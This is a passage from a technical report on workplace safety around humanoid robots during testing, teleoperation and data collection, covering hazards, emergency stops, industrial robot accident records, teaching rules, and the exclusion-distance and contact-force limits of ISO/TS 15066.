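# Safety of people working beside humanoid robots during testing, teleoperation and data collection

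## People, robots and hazards on a humanoid test floor

A humanoid robot has a trunk, two arms and usually two legs, and is meant to work in places designed for people. In the IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), a report on the standards such robots still lack, Oitzman, Prather and Little counted more than 160 models from over 120 companies, with an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. Long before such a robot reaches a customer, engineers and operators work within its reach every day. They switch it on, load new software, push it, watch it fall and pick it up again. They mostly do so without the built-in protection that modern factory robots have. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from a German research institute, reports that humanoids had no certified safety functions of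 the kind found on collaborative robot arms.

A policy is the trained program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. A whole-body policy commands the legs, trunk and arms together and keeps the robot balanced. Engineers train many policies on demonstration data, which are recordings of a person doing a task, with or without a robot. A data collector is a worker who makes these recordings, often through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot in real time with a headset, motion-capture suit, exoskeleton or controller. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual* includes an example from outside researchers, who had a humanoid copy a person's movements using a single camera, then used the recordings to train it to put on a shoe and unload objects by itself.

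### A test session from power-on to shutdown

The Unitree G1 is a convenient robot to follow through a session. It is small (35 kg, about 1.3 m tall), and the *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, its German distributor, describes every step of starting the robot and shutting it down.

Suppose four people are present. The operator holds the remote control. The spotter's only task is to watch the robot and the people, and to stop the robot if needed. An engineer sits at the computer that runs the policy, and a data collector waits with a headset and hand controllers. Roles vary between labs, and in a small one the operator may also be the spotter, which leaves nobody whose only task is to watch. Once the robot can move, all four should stay outside the exclusion zone, the floor area nobody may enter while the robot's motors can move it. The operator and spotter stand at its edge, on different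 sides. The engineer's desk is further back but in sight of the robot. The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety* guidance also places the main controls outside the hazardous area, with a clear view of the machine.

The session begins with two people threading a rope through buckles on the robot's shoulders, tying it, and hooking it to a gantry, an overhead frame that holds the robot up or catches it if it falls. The rope or strap between the robot and the gantry is called the tether. They raise the robot until its feet leave the floor and check that no limbs have tangled. One of them presses the power button on the battery in the robot's side and steps back. The robot takes about a minute to boot, and its joints are limp during that time.

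The operator then selects damping mode, in which the motors resist movement but don't drive the limbs, and after that a ready posture, which the limbs swing into within five seconds. Somebody lowers the tether until the feet touch the floor. The operator starts the motion program, the robot begins to balance by itself, and a person has to walk up and take the hook off. Unitree Robotics (2024) gives the same order in its manual for the G1, which steps in place as soon as the program starts and is unhooked once the motion has steadied. People are probably most exposed while removing the hook, because the robot is moving under its own program and the person beside it has both hands busy above its shoulders.

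The engineer then starts the new policy while the operator and the spotter watch, each holding a stop control. (On the larger H1, the engineer has to hand control to the new software earlier, while the robot still hangs in damping mode. Otherwise the built-in program keeps sending its own commands alongside the new ones, and the robot may jitter.) If the day's work is recording, the data collector puts on the headset and drives the robot's arms through a task, such as moving a cup to a shelf, dozens of times. Somebody has to put the cup back between takes, and unless the operator stops the robot first, that person is inside the exclusion zone while the robot can still move.

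To shut the robot down, someone hooks the tether back onto the standing robot and raises the tether until it is taut. The operator selects damping mode, and someone beside the robot holds down the battery switch for two seconds. A G1 can be shut down without the gantry, but then someone has to catch it as it loses balance, with one hand between its legs and the other on a bracket behind its shoulders. MYBOTSHOP describes this method but advises against it.

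Some models need even more handling. According to MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree R1 User Manual*, the R1 cannot keep its own balance while standing up, so an operator must grip a handle behind its shoulder at every start and hold on until the remote control confirms that the robot is under control. An operator could not do this while following the rule for a four-legged robot in the University of Melbourne's *Operational Health & Safety* pages, which is to stay at least 2 m away and never try to restrain it by hand.

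### What can hurt them

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists robot hazards including impact, crushing, flying parts, electricity and tripping. All of these also exist around humanoids, in somewhat different proportions.

The most obvious hazard is being hit by a limb. Fraunhofer IPA programmed a G1 to swing its hand down about 30 cm in 0.7 seconds, an unhurried movement, and measured a peak force of about 190 newtons. When the researchers halved the time, the force rose to about 500 newtons. They cite pain thresholds for brief contact of 220 newtons on the abdomen and 280 on the hand, so changing one number in the software can make a tolerable gesture painful. When the whole robot walked into the gauge at about 1 m/s, it hit with up to 530 newtons. The researchers expect the lighter collisions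 with a G1 to cause injuries that heal, but think bigger robots could cause lasting ones.

A humanoid robot's joints can pinch or crush fingers and hands. Fraunhofer IPA measured about 130 newtons between the G1's upper arm and its body. This is more dangerous than it sounds because a trapped finger cannot recoil the way a struck one can. The knee can exert more force. Its motor can produce up to 120 newton-metres of torque, and force is torque divided by distance from the axis, so a hand caught 10 cm from the centre of the joint could in principle take 1,200 newtons, about the weight of a 120 kg mass. An engineer folding the legs to pack the robot into its case has hands there, and should be sure that the battery is off.

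The robot can also fall on someone. A humanoid of average height that falls without bending reaches 163 cm from its feet, and further if its arms are out. The floor area it could strike is called the fall zone. Even a flat battery can cause a fall, as with the H1, which runs on two and goes down if either runs out. Oitzman, Prather and Little point out that a collapsing humanoid of 60 kg or more may also trap whatever is underneath it.

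A robot can drop what it is holding, and the robot itself can fall if its support gives way. A G1 can carry about 3 kg in each arm. If its software misjudges the object and the grip slips, the load may land on the foot of the person standing at the table. If the tether knot slips while someone is crouching to straighten the ankles of a robot hanging from a gantry, the 35 kg robot falls on that person.

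The battery is a hazard even when the robot is still. The G1's lithium pack stores roughly 420 watt-hours, several times as much as a laptop's, and a connector on the back of the neck is wired directly to it. A metal tool touching both contacts could cause a burn or start a fire. At around 50 volts, a serious shock is less likely than a burn, but wet hands increase the risk. MYBOTSHOP tells users to let a warm pack cool before charging it and to use only the official charger, but a team in a hurry to start the next run will be tempted to skip both rules.

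Worn equipment can strain a data collector even when the robot works correctly and never touches them. Over a shift, the weight of a headset on the neck and an exoskeleton on raised arms can cause a sore shoulder.

### Stopping the robot

An emergency stop is a control that a person presses to halt the robot, and it overrides all other commands. How the robot halts depends on the stop category. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* briefly defines each.

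A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm may then leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest under control before the power goes off. This takes about a second on one industrial controller made by ABB, described in *Protective stop and emergency stop*. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on and the machine holds still, ready to resume. It is useful for pauses, but *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, allows only categories 0 and 1 for shutdown in danger.

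A protective stop is automatic, whereas a person has to trigger an emergency stop. The robot stops when a laser scanner detects someone crossing a line, for example, or when the controller registers a joint moving too fast. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both kinds of stop, with the emergency stop independent. In ABB's safety manual, *Robot stopping functions* classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards. This matters because a G1 at its top speed of 2 m/s covers a metre in half a second, and a spotter needs much of that time just to react.

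All of this comes from machines that stay put when their motors stop. A legged robot may fall over, so Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop in mid-stride can make matters worse. The G1's so-called emergency stop is a two-button command for damping mode, after which the robot sinks slowly to the ground. It fits none of the three categories well, because the battery stays on, as in category 2, but the robot does not hold its position. The command also goes through the same remote control that steers the robot. On the R1, MYBOTSHOP has the operator hold the buttons for more than five seconds, which is a very long time beside a malfunctioning robot. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reported that Melonee Wise, speaking at a trade show as chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained that the industry did not even have the "easy big red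 button".

### Which protections come first

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. From most to least preferred, the measures are removing the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, adding a physical or technical safeguard, instructing people, and giving them protective equipment. A measure ranks lower the more it depends on somebody doing the right thing at the right moment.

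Hazards on a humanoid floor can sometimes be removed. The G1 can get up from lying on its back, so on flat, hard ground nobody has to hold its shoulders during start-up, and everyone can stand clear. MYBOTSHOP advises against this when dexterous hands are fitted, since they may break. Substitution can mean trying a risky new policy on a 35 kg robot before a full-size one, or swapping metal grippers for soft ones, as the University of Illinois suggests for robots in its labs. Engineering controls include the gantry, a fence with a gate that stops the robot when it opens, and software limits on speed and force. Fraunhofer IPA's hand-swing figures support the speed limit, although a limit in uncertified software is only as reliable as the software.

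Instruction includes training, the spotter and floor markings, which count as instruction because they stop only people who respect them. The spotter has a close parallel in factory practice. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Measures When Operating the Robot* calls for two people to work together, with one ready to press the emergency stop. For protective equipment, Fraunhofer IPA recommends safety shoes around humanoids. These protect toes from a dropped 3 kg load but would not protect a person's shoulder if the robot fell on it.

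OSHA notes that current robot standards use a shorter, three-step version of this ranking, which puts most of the duty on the manufacturer and the firm that installs the robot, and the rest on the employer. A company testing its own humanoid often fills all three roles, so it doesn't receive a finished machine whose dangers an outside party has already reduced.

### Why development is different

In a factory at full production, the basic protection is to keep people away from the robot while it runs. Development cannot work that way for long, because somebody has to hook and unhook the tether, reset the objects and inspect a noisy ankle. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing and programming rather than normal operation. According to OSHA, the most common problem among human errors is familiarity, which leads people to put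 themselves in dangerous positions while working on a machine they know well.

No one yet knows how the robot will behave, either. Unlike a welding arm, which repeats its path, a humanoid moves in ways that depend on the policy, the task, the floor and anything that bumps into it. Beiter and colleagues, in the IEEE study group's chapter on stability, judge that testing all such combinations in advance would stretch the limits of what is practicable. Under the University of Illinois' *Robot Manipulator Safety Rules*, users must keep a hand on the emergency stop whenever they run new code. The code on a humanoid test floor may be new every day, so in practice users would need to keep a hand on the stop during every run.

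A firmware update can change the stop control. To stop the G1, the operator presses L1 and A on firmware version 1.0.2, but L2 and B on version 1.0.4. MYBOTSHOP's tables for version 1.0.4 list no function for L1 and A.

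## From 1979: Deaths beside industrial robots and the rules for teaching them

Factory workers died while working beside robots decades before companies began testing humanoids on shop floors, and factories now have settled rules for anyone who must stand next to a robot that is powered on. Those rules are a sensible starting point for a humanoid lab, but some of them only work if the robot has a fixed base.

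### Two early deaths

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, died on 25 January 1979. The plant kept castings on tall storage racks, and one-ton vehicles with mechanical arms fetched them automatically. As Posch recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), the inventory system had a fault that day, so the plant sent Williams to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of the rack, where one of the vehicles crushed him from behind with its arm. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counts this as the country's first robot-related death and adds that the robot kept working for half an hour before anyone found his body.

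The vehicle could move because the system was still running. Posch mentions no gate or sensor that would have stopped it when Williams climbed in, and evidently nobody was watching.

In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, was trying to fix a robot arm behind a safety fence at a Kawasaki plant in Japan. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but according to Posch, who draws on press reports, Urada climbed over it instead. He then accidentally started the arm while it was in manual mode, and it crushed him. His colleagues could have cut the power by opening the fence, but they did not know this and were unfamiliar with the robot's controls.

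Posch doesn't say why Urada climbed over the fence. Urada may have wanted the power on, since some faults only show while an arm is moving. If opening a fence always shuts off the robot, people who need to see it running have a reason to get around the fence.

In 1984 a 34-year-old American operator of a die-casting system also bypassed a gate, three weeks after finishing a one-week robotics course. He crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, apparently thinking that the space behind the robot was safe, and the back end of the robot crushed him. OSHA describes a very similar accident, possibly the same one, in which the back of a robot pinned a worker against a post known as a "safety pole". The post created a place where a worker could be crushed, as the upright of a gantry could beside a humanoid.

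### How often robots kill and injure workers

Layne works at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, and had access to the case descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched the descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017, or between one and two a year on average.

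Thirty-four of the deaths involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. Robots at die-casting and injection-moulding machines were involved in six deaths, the most of any type, followed by forklifts and welding robots with four each. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. Being caught or compressed by equipment killed 25 people, and being struck by an object or machine killed five.

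At least 24 of the 41 died during maintenance. The descriptions specify the job in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of those 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne did not separately count deaths during programming or normal operation. The other 17 deaths are those whose descriptions don't mention maintenance, and some of the descriptions are very short, especially those from the early years.

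The number of deaths stayed roughly level from one five-year period to the next, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot may have fallen. But Layne had no figures for how many people worked near robots or for how long, so this study can't be used to calculate the risk per hour inside the fence.

Layne also suspects that the search missed some deaths, and an earlier count suggests that the total depends heavily on the source. Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article for a robotics trade association, reported 27 deaths in OSHA's incident reports from 1984 to 2013 and stressed how rare they were. Layne's figures include 32 deaths from 1992 to 2012, a period nine years shorter.

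Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied mostly non-fatal injuries in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the reports that US employers must send OSHA when a worker is admitted to hospital or loses a body part or an eye. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, with 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. A walking humanoid could plausibly cause both kinds of injury, because it has a gripper at hand height and feet that can land on someone else's. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot. The OSHA reports don't cover less serious injuries or near misses.

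The largest and newest count comes from Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They confirmed 1,076 robot-related claims after three reviewers read 2,399 candidates. Open wounds and bruises were the most common injuries. About 85% of the claims involved only medical care, with at most a week off work. Six workers could never work again, and their claims made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

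Some of these injuries were not caused by a moving robot. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58% of claims, overexertion for 21%, and slips, trips and falls for 11%. The robot had power in 522 cases and no power in 202, and the rest were unclear. The overexertion cases include people lifting or pushing robot equipment. Two engineers who lift a 35 kg G1 into its case run the same risk, and a stop control would not protect them from it.

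Suresh and colleagues classed three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but they used the word broadly, for applications such as welding and assembly. Robots on a fixed base were involved in 87% of the claims. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current international standard for industrial robots, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be collaborative. The Ohio figure therefore doesn't measure how often modern force-limited arms hurt people.

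Yearly claims in Ohio fell by about half over the period. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Most very large employers are missing from the data because they insure themselves. Temporary staffing agencies employed 114 of the injured workers, 98 of whom worked in manufacturing settings. Suresh and colleagues say temporary workers often don't know the workplace and get too little safety training. A humanoid company that uses temporary staff to collect data would have the same problem.

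*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* lists 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. There are only scattered records of more recent American deaths. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" show 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024, the latest a death under a robot arm. Nine were fatal, but one of those deaths was from natural causes, and the one-line descriptions of some of the other deaths mention a different machine.

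None of these counts has a category for development work. The main evidence of the dangers of such work is still the Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cites, and the rest is individual cases.

### The engineer at Tesla's Texas factory

One such case happened in 2021 at Tesla's factory in Austin. Ivanova (2023), in *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, relays an account that two unnamed witnesses gave to the news outlet The Information. An engineer began work on three robots without realising that only two were off. The third kept moving, pinned them against a surface and dug its claws into the engineer's back and arm. Another worker pressed an emergency stop. The engineer got free and then fell down a scrap metal chute.

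Tesla did not answer Ivanova's request for comment, but it had filed an injury report with the county about a cut or open wound from a robot, which supports the basic story. The details come from the two witnesses. Ivanova does not say whether the engineer was repairing the robots or changing their software. The danger is the same either way. Software work doesn't feel like entering a machine, so an engineer thinking about code may never check which robots have power.

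Like Urada, the engineer could not stop the robot once it had hold of them, but this time a colleague close by knew which button to press.

### The rules for standing inside the fence

Someone who programs a robot arm often has to stand close enough to see the gripper meet the part. The programmer usually uses a teach pendant, a portable control unit, to move the arm to one position after another and save each one, until the robot has a path it can repeat alone. OSHA allows programming inside the fence only in manual mode, in which the robot takes its commands from the pendant instead of running its normal program. Some of the usual safeguards may be off in this mode, so other measures have to make up for them.

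One is low speed, which OSHA sets at no more than 10 inches (250 mm) per second for any part of the application during teaching. If a person takes half a second to react, the arm covers at most 12.5 cm in that time, so the person has a fair chance of stepping back. But the motors are just as strong at low speed, and a slow arm can still crush someone against a post, which is why OSHA also wants enough clearance around the robot. Many of the people in Layne's study died trapped, so clearance probably matters as much as speed.

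Another is the enabling device, a three-position switch that the programmer holds throughout and that is often part of the pendant. The robot can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position, and even then it needs a separate command. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot.

Letting go of the switch should stop the robot, since a person who faints or runs will drop it. But people also clench their hands when something hits them or when they get an electric shock, and on a simple two-position switch a clenched hand would keep the robot running. A well-designed device therefore also stops the robot when squeezed fully, and it stays off while the hand relaxes back through the middle position, so that the robot does not restart as the person lets go. The device relies on reflex, which helps when there may be no time to find a button. It might have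 helped Urada, who set the arm off in manual mode.

The programmer also needs sole control of the robot. While the robot is under pendant control, no other panel, computer or neighbouring machine can start it. Engineers call this single point of control. OSHA extends the requirement to the equipment around the robot. Other machines in the cell that share the enabling device's circuit stop along with the robot.

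For jobs that don't need the robot to move, such as replacing a part, US regulation 29 CFR 1910.147 requires lockout. The worker shuts the machine down, disconnects it from its energy supply, puts a personal padlock on the disconnect switch, releases any stored energy and tries to start the machine to make sure it won't start. If a repair needs power, OSHA wants the robot in manual mode.

A robot that has stopped but still has power can look exactly like one without power. Lockout would have prevented three accidents in which machines started moving while people worked on or near them. In one of OSHA's examples, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. In another, someone wiped the reflector of a light sensor. The sensor then sent the signal the robot needed to continue, and the robot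 resumed its path and hit the person. Layne describes a death in which a laser-guided forklift started up again while a worker was removing debris from it.

The 2025 edition of the international standard ISO 10218-1 still contains requirements for single point of control, speed monitoring, the enabling function and protection from unexpected start-up. ISO lists changes to the requirements for modes among the main revisions since 2011. OSHA's manual still refers to the 2012 American standard, so a lab that wants to use the 250 mm/s limit should check it against the current text. The lab should also read part 2 of the ISO standard, which covers the protection of people during functional testing and programming.

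### How far the rules carry over to humanoids

Teaching an arm is similar to recording demonstration data on a humanoid. In both cases a person takes the robot through a task, often from close by, and the robot later does the task without them. But an arm repeats the positions the programmer saved, while a humanoid's policy produces new movements from its sensor readings, possibly including some that nobody demonstrated. Engineers therefore learn less from a careful teaching session about what a humanoid will do next than about what an arm will do.

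The base matters even more, because much of the teaching procedure makes sense only for fixed industrial robots, the only kind an older version of OSHA's manual covers. When a factory arm loses power, its brakes clamp the joints and it stays roughly where it is. ISO has a separate design requirement for holding position. A standing humanoid that loses power collapses, and anyone close enough to be teaching it is probably within its fall zone, so letting go of the enabling device could cause an accident. Damping mode helps by making the G1 sink slowly, but a person who knows that the robot will come down may still hesitate, and the device depends on them letting go by reflex.

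Slow motion is also less useful for data collection. Fraunhofer IPA measured an unhurried hand swing at an average of around 430 mm/s, well above the 250 mm/s limit for teaching. A data collector could move a cup to a shelf at 250 mm/s, but the recordings would take longer and the policy would probably learn to move at that speed. Some tasks, such as shaking out a shirt, can't be done slowly.

The teaching limit of 250 mm/s is almost impossible for a legged robot to keep. A robot with its centre of mass 90 cm above the floor tips over like an upside-down pendulum. A small lean grows almost threefold in a time equal to the square root of height divided by gravity, here about 0.3 seconds. To catch itself with a 30 cm step in that time, the robot has to move its foot at 1 m/s. At 250 mm/s the foot would move only 7.5 cm, and the robot would probably fall. Software cannot limit the speed of the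 fall. If a 163 cm robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at nearly 7 m/s, about 28 times the teaching limit.

These problems mostly disappear if the robot cannot fall. A humanoid with its pelvis bolted to a heavy stand is similar to a pair of fixed arms, so for arm tasks a lab could apply the factory rules almost unchanged, provided the arms have brakes or another way to hold still without power. A gantry provides some of the same protection for robots that need to use their legs.

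Following some of the factory rules would require new equipment. A data collector usually has a controller in each hand and may be wearing a headset. An enabling switch in the controller's grip would stop the robot if the data collector flinched, but the colleague who is putting the cup back on the table couldn't use it. That colleague needs a separate switch, wired so that the robot can move only while both people hold theirs.

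Single point of control is easy to lose in a humanoid lab, where the remote control, the computer running the policy and the teleoperation headset may all be able to command the same robot. The H1's jitter under two sets of commands is a mild example of what can happen. A lab can prevent this with software that lets only one device command the robot at a time, as long as the emergency stop works whichever device is in command.

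Lockout also needs adapting, because a humanoid carries its energy supply inside it and has no wall switch to padlock. The nearest equivalent is to remove the battery, or both batteries on an H1, and lock it away until the work is finished. The robot has to be lying down or hanging securely first, because a standing robot's raised weight is also stored energy, which removing the battery would release.

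## From 2006: Exclusion distances and limits on contact

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1 contained some requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, and ISO added detail in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. In its introduction, ISO pointed out that a job that needs manual work partway through is hard to automate if people must stay behind a fence while the robot runs.

Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot can stop and wait while someone is in its space, or a person can guide it by hand. It can also keep working by itself near people if it stays far enough away to stop in time (speed and separation monitoring) or moves gently enough that contact does no harm (power and force limiting).

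In February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, ISO incorporated the specification into a new edition of ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The contact limits did not change. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of how engineers derive these limits, notes that they are now in Annex M of part 2, so a lab can work from either document.

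### Keeping a distance

The separation distance is the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before an approaching person reaches it. Engineers calculate it by adding the distances the person and the robot each travel before the robot stops, plus allowances for imperfect sensors.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while its arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then moves another 0.2 m in the 0.4 seconds it takes to stop.

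| Term | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | Walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time) | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | Robot speed × reaction time | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| Robot's stopping travel | Worst case from tests or the manufacturer | 0.2 m |
| Sensor intrusion, plus position errors for person and robot | From sensor and robot data | 0.3 m |
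| Separation distance | Sum | 1.4 m |

In *Humanoid robots*, lecture slides from the Czech Technical University, Hoffmann (2024) explains that reaction time covers detecting the person, processing the signal and triggering the stop. Stopping time runs from that trigger until the robot is still. It varies with the robot's posture, speed, load and planned motion, so a lab needs the worst-case stopping time. Sensor intrusion is how far a hand can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.

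More than half of the 1.4 m is the distance the person walks. A faster robot requires more separation because it takes longer to stop, and the person keeps walking in the meantime. If the same arm moved at 2 m/s and braked equally hard, it would need 0.8 seconds and 0.8 m to stop, and the separation distance would be about 2.7 m.

The example assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, which people can exceed. The approach speeds in ISO 13855 (ISO, 2010) cover walking and reaching but not running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in half a second, which is 0.7 m more than the example allows for. A lab can ban running and keep cables off the floor near the robot, but the calculated distance won't protect a person who trips towards the robot.

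The required distance also depends on which part of the robot the system tracks. In a case study by Hoffmann, the formula gave 1.17 m, but the system tracked only the robot's base. Adding the arm's full reach of 0.8 m brought the distance to 1.97 m.

A lab should test the safe distance as well as calculate it. In *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a protocol from the European robot safety project COVR, testers measure the gap left between the arm and a test object after the arm has fully stopped. They report the gap for every test because it may vary with the obstacle, the arm and the sensor.

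### Marking and guarding the floor

Suppose a lab bolts a humanoid's pelvis to a stand for arm work, and the robot's hands reach 0.7 m from the centre of the stand. With the numbers above, the edge of the exclusion zone should be at least 2.1 m from the centre. The lab can mark this edge with tape, but the robot will not stop if a distracted visitor crosses the tape.

A light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts, stops the robot when something breaks a beam. But it only detects people while they are crossing it, so if someone has already walked through and is crouching behind the robot, a colleague could restart the robot. The restart button should therefore be outside the exclusion zone, at a spot with a view of the whole floor.

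A laser scanner can detect people who stay inside an area. It sweeps a flat beam across the area, often at about shin height, and misses anything above the beam or behind a solid object. A person leaning forward can have their hands most of a metre ahead of their shins, so with such a scanner the 0.3 m allowance is far too small, and the separation distance in the example grows to about 2 m. The scanner also detects the feet of a free-standing humanoid. If engineers set it to ignore the floor where the robot stands, it will also ignore a person standing there.

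An interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate. But people may still be inside after the gate is closed, and the switch can't detect a person who climbs over the fence, as Urada did.

In principle, cameras can follow people through the whole space. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, point out that the system has to track every person who enters, early enough for the robot to react fully. It can easily lose a person hidden behind a colleague or a gantry post. More recent systems use deep learning to find people. The one in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lets the robot speed up when everybody is far enough away.

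Hoffmann objects that a vision system that works 99.9% of the time is not good enough. A system that takes 30 pictures a second and misses a person in one picture out of a thousand will miss them about every 33 seconds. One miss may be harmless, but several in a row could use up the whole reaction time. By comparison, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, requires safety functions to reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

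### How much contact is too much

Power and force limiting is based on the assumption that the robot and the person will sometimes touch. The standard divides the body into 12 regions, each with a maximum force, and lists maximum pressures for 29 points within them. A robot has to meet both kinds of contact limits. Padding on a robot's forearm lowers the pressure by spreading the force over a larger area, but the force may still hurt deeper tissue or knock the person over.

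The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz with 100 volunteers. The researchers pressed a small probe against each point until the volunteer felt the pressure turn into pain. According to DGUV, each limit is the third quartile of the results, which means three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below that pressure.

The force limits have a weaker basis. They come from a survey of 180 publications and refer to very slight injuries rather than the start of pain. The final report on later experiments funded by DGUV stated that nobody had ever verified the existing limits on human subjects.

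The force limit for the chest is 140 N if the robot clamps the person against something, such as a wall. For a brief impact from which the person can recoil, the limit doubles to 280 N, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. Fraunhofer IPA's pain thresholds for brief contact are doubled in the same way.

*ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) shows that the specification defines brief contact in two ways, by whether the body part can recoil and by how long the force lasts. If a gripper pins a hand to a table, the hand takes a sharp peak of force and then a steady squeeze. The peak is brief but the hand can't recoil, so two assessors could disagree about which limit applies to the peak. DGUV uses the brief-contact limit for the peak and the clamping limit for the squeeze.

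Testers measure these forces by having the robot hit a fixed gauge containing a spring about as stiff as the body part. A lab can also estimate the force before the robot moves. A lawsuit against Figure AI, a humanoid maker, includes allegations about an impact test.

### Calculating the force of an impact

The model behind the limits treats the robot part and the body part as two masses, with the tissue between them as a spring. Zanella and colleagues derive it in a few steps. The robot part hits at speed v and slows down while the body part speeds up. The tissue is most compressed at the moment when both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed, and the kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, which combines the robot part's mass and the body part's mass:

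1/μ = 1/(robot mass) + 1/(body mass)

All of the lost energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, and setting the two energies equal gives

F = v√(kμ)

It makes no difference whether the robot then bounces off, because the force has already peaked.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits someone's chest at 2 m/s. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the standard's values for the chest as a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. The reduced mass is 3 × 40 / 43, or about 2.8 kg. The force is the speed times the square root of 25,000 × 2.8, which is about 264, so at 2 m/s it is about 530 N, nearly twice the brief-contact limit of 280 N. To meet the limit, the arm must slow to 280 / 264, or about 1.06 m/s.

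If the person has their back against a wall, they can't recoil. The reduced mass is then the arm's full 3 kg, the limit is 140 N, and the arm may move at only about 0.5 m/s.

Stopping the robot when it senses a collision does little to soften the first blow. In the chest example, the force peaks about 17 milliseconds after the arm touches the person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites experiments in which robots that stopped on contact reacted too slowly to reduce the first peak significantly. The arm therefore has to already be moving slowly enough when it hits someone. Stopping on contact is still worthwhile because it can prevent a bump from turning into a long squeeze.

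The same formula gives very different speeds for other parts of the body. The table uses DGUV's force limits, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's stiffnesses and masses, and the same 3 kg arm.

| Body region | Clamping limit | Brief-contact limit | Stiffness | Mass | Highest speed, brief contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.18 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.25 m/s |
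| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.06 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.32 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.45 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.62 m/s |

The limit for the head is not doubled for brief contact. The head is also stiff because little soft tissue covers the bone, so the force rises quickly. At 2 m/s the arm would hit the face with about 730 N, eleven times the limit. DGUV doesn't want designers to rely on the head limits at all. The layout should keep the robot away from people's heads, and the robot must never touch their eyes or larynx. Engineers can do this for an arm on a table by keeping its movements low. But the shoulders of a humanoid of average height are only slightly below those of the people around it, so its hands can easily reach their faces.

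If a robot can't detect which part of a person it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for contact with the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a Franka Panda, a light research arm, of about 0.15 m/s for brief contact and 0.10 m/s where clamping is possible. With good information about the person and no risk of clamping, the same arm could move more than ten times as fast in many situations.

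### How far to trust the numbers

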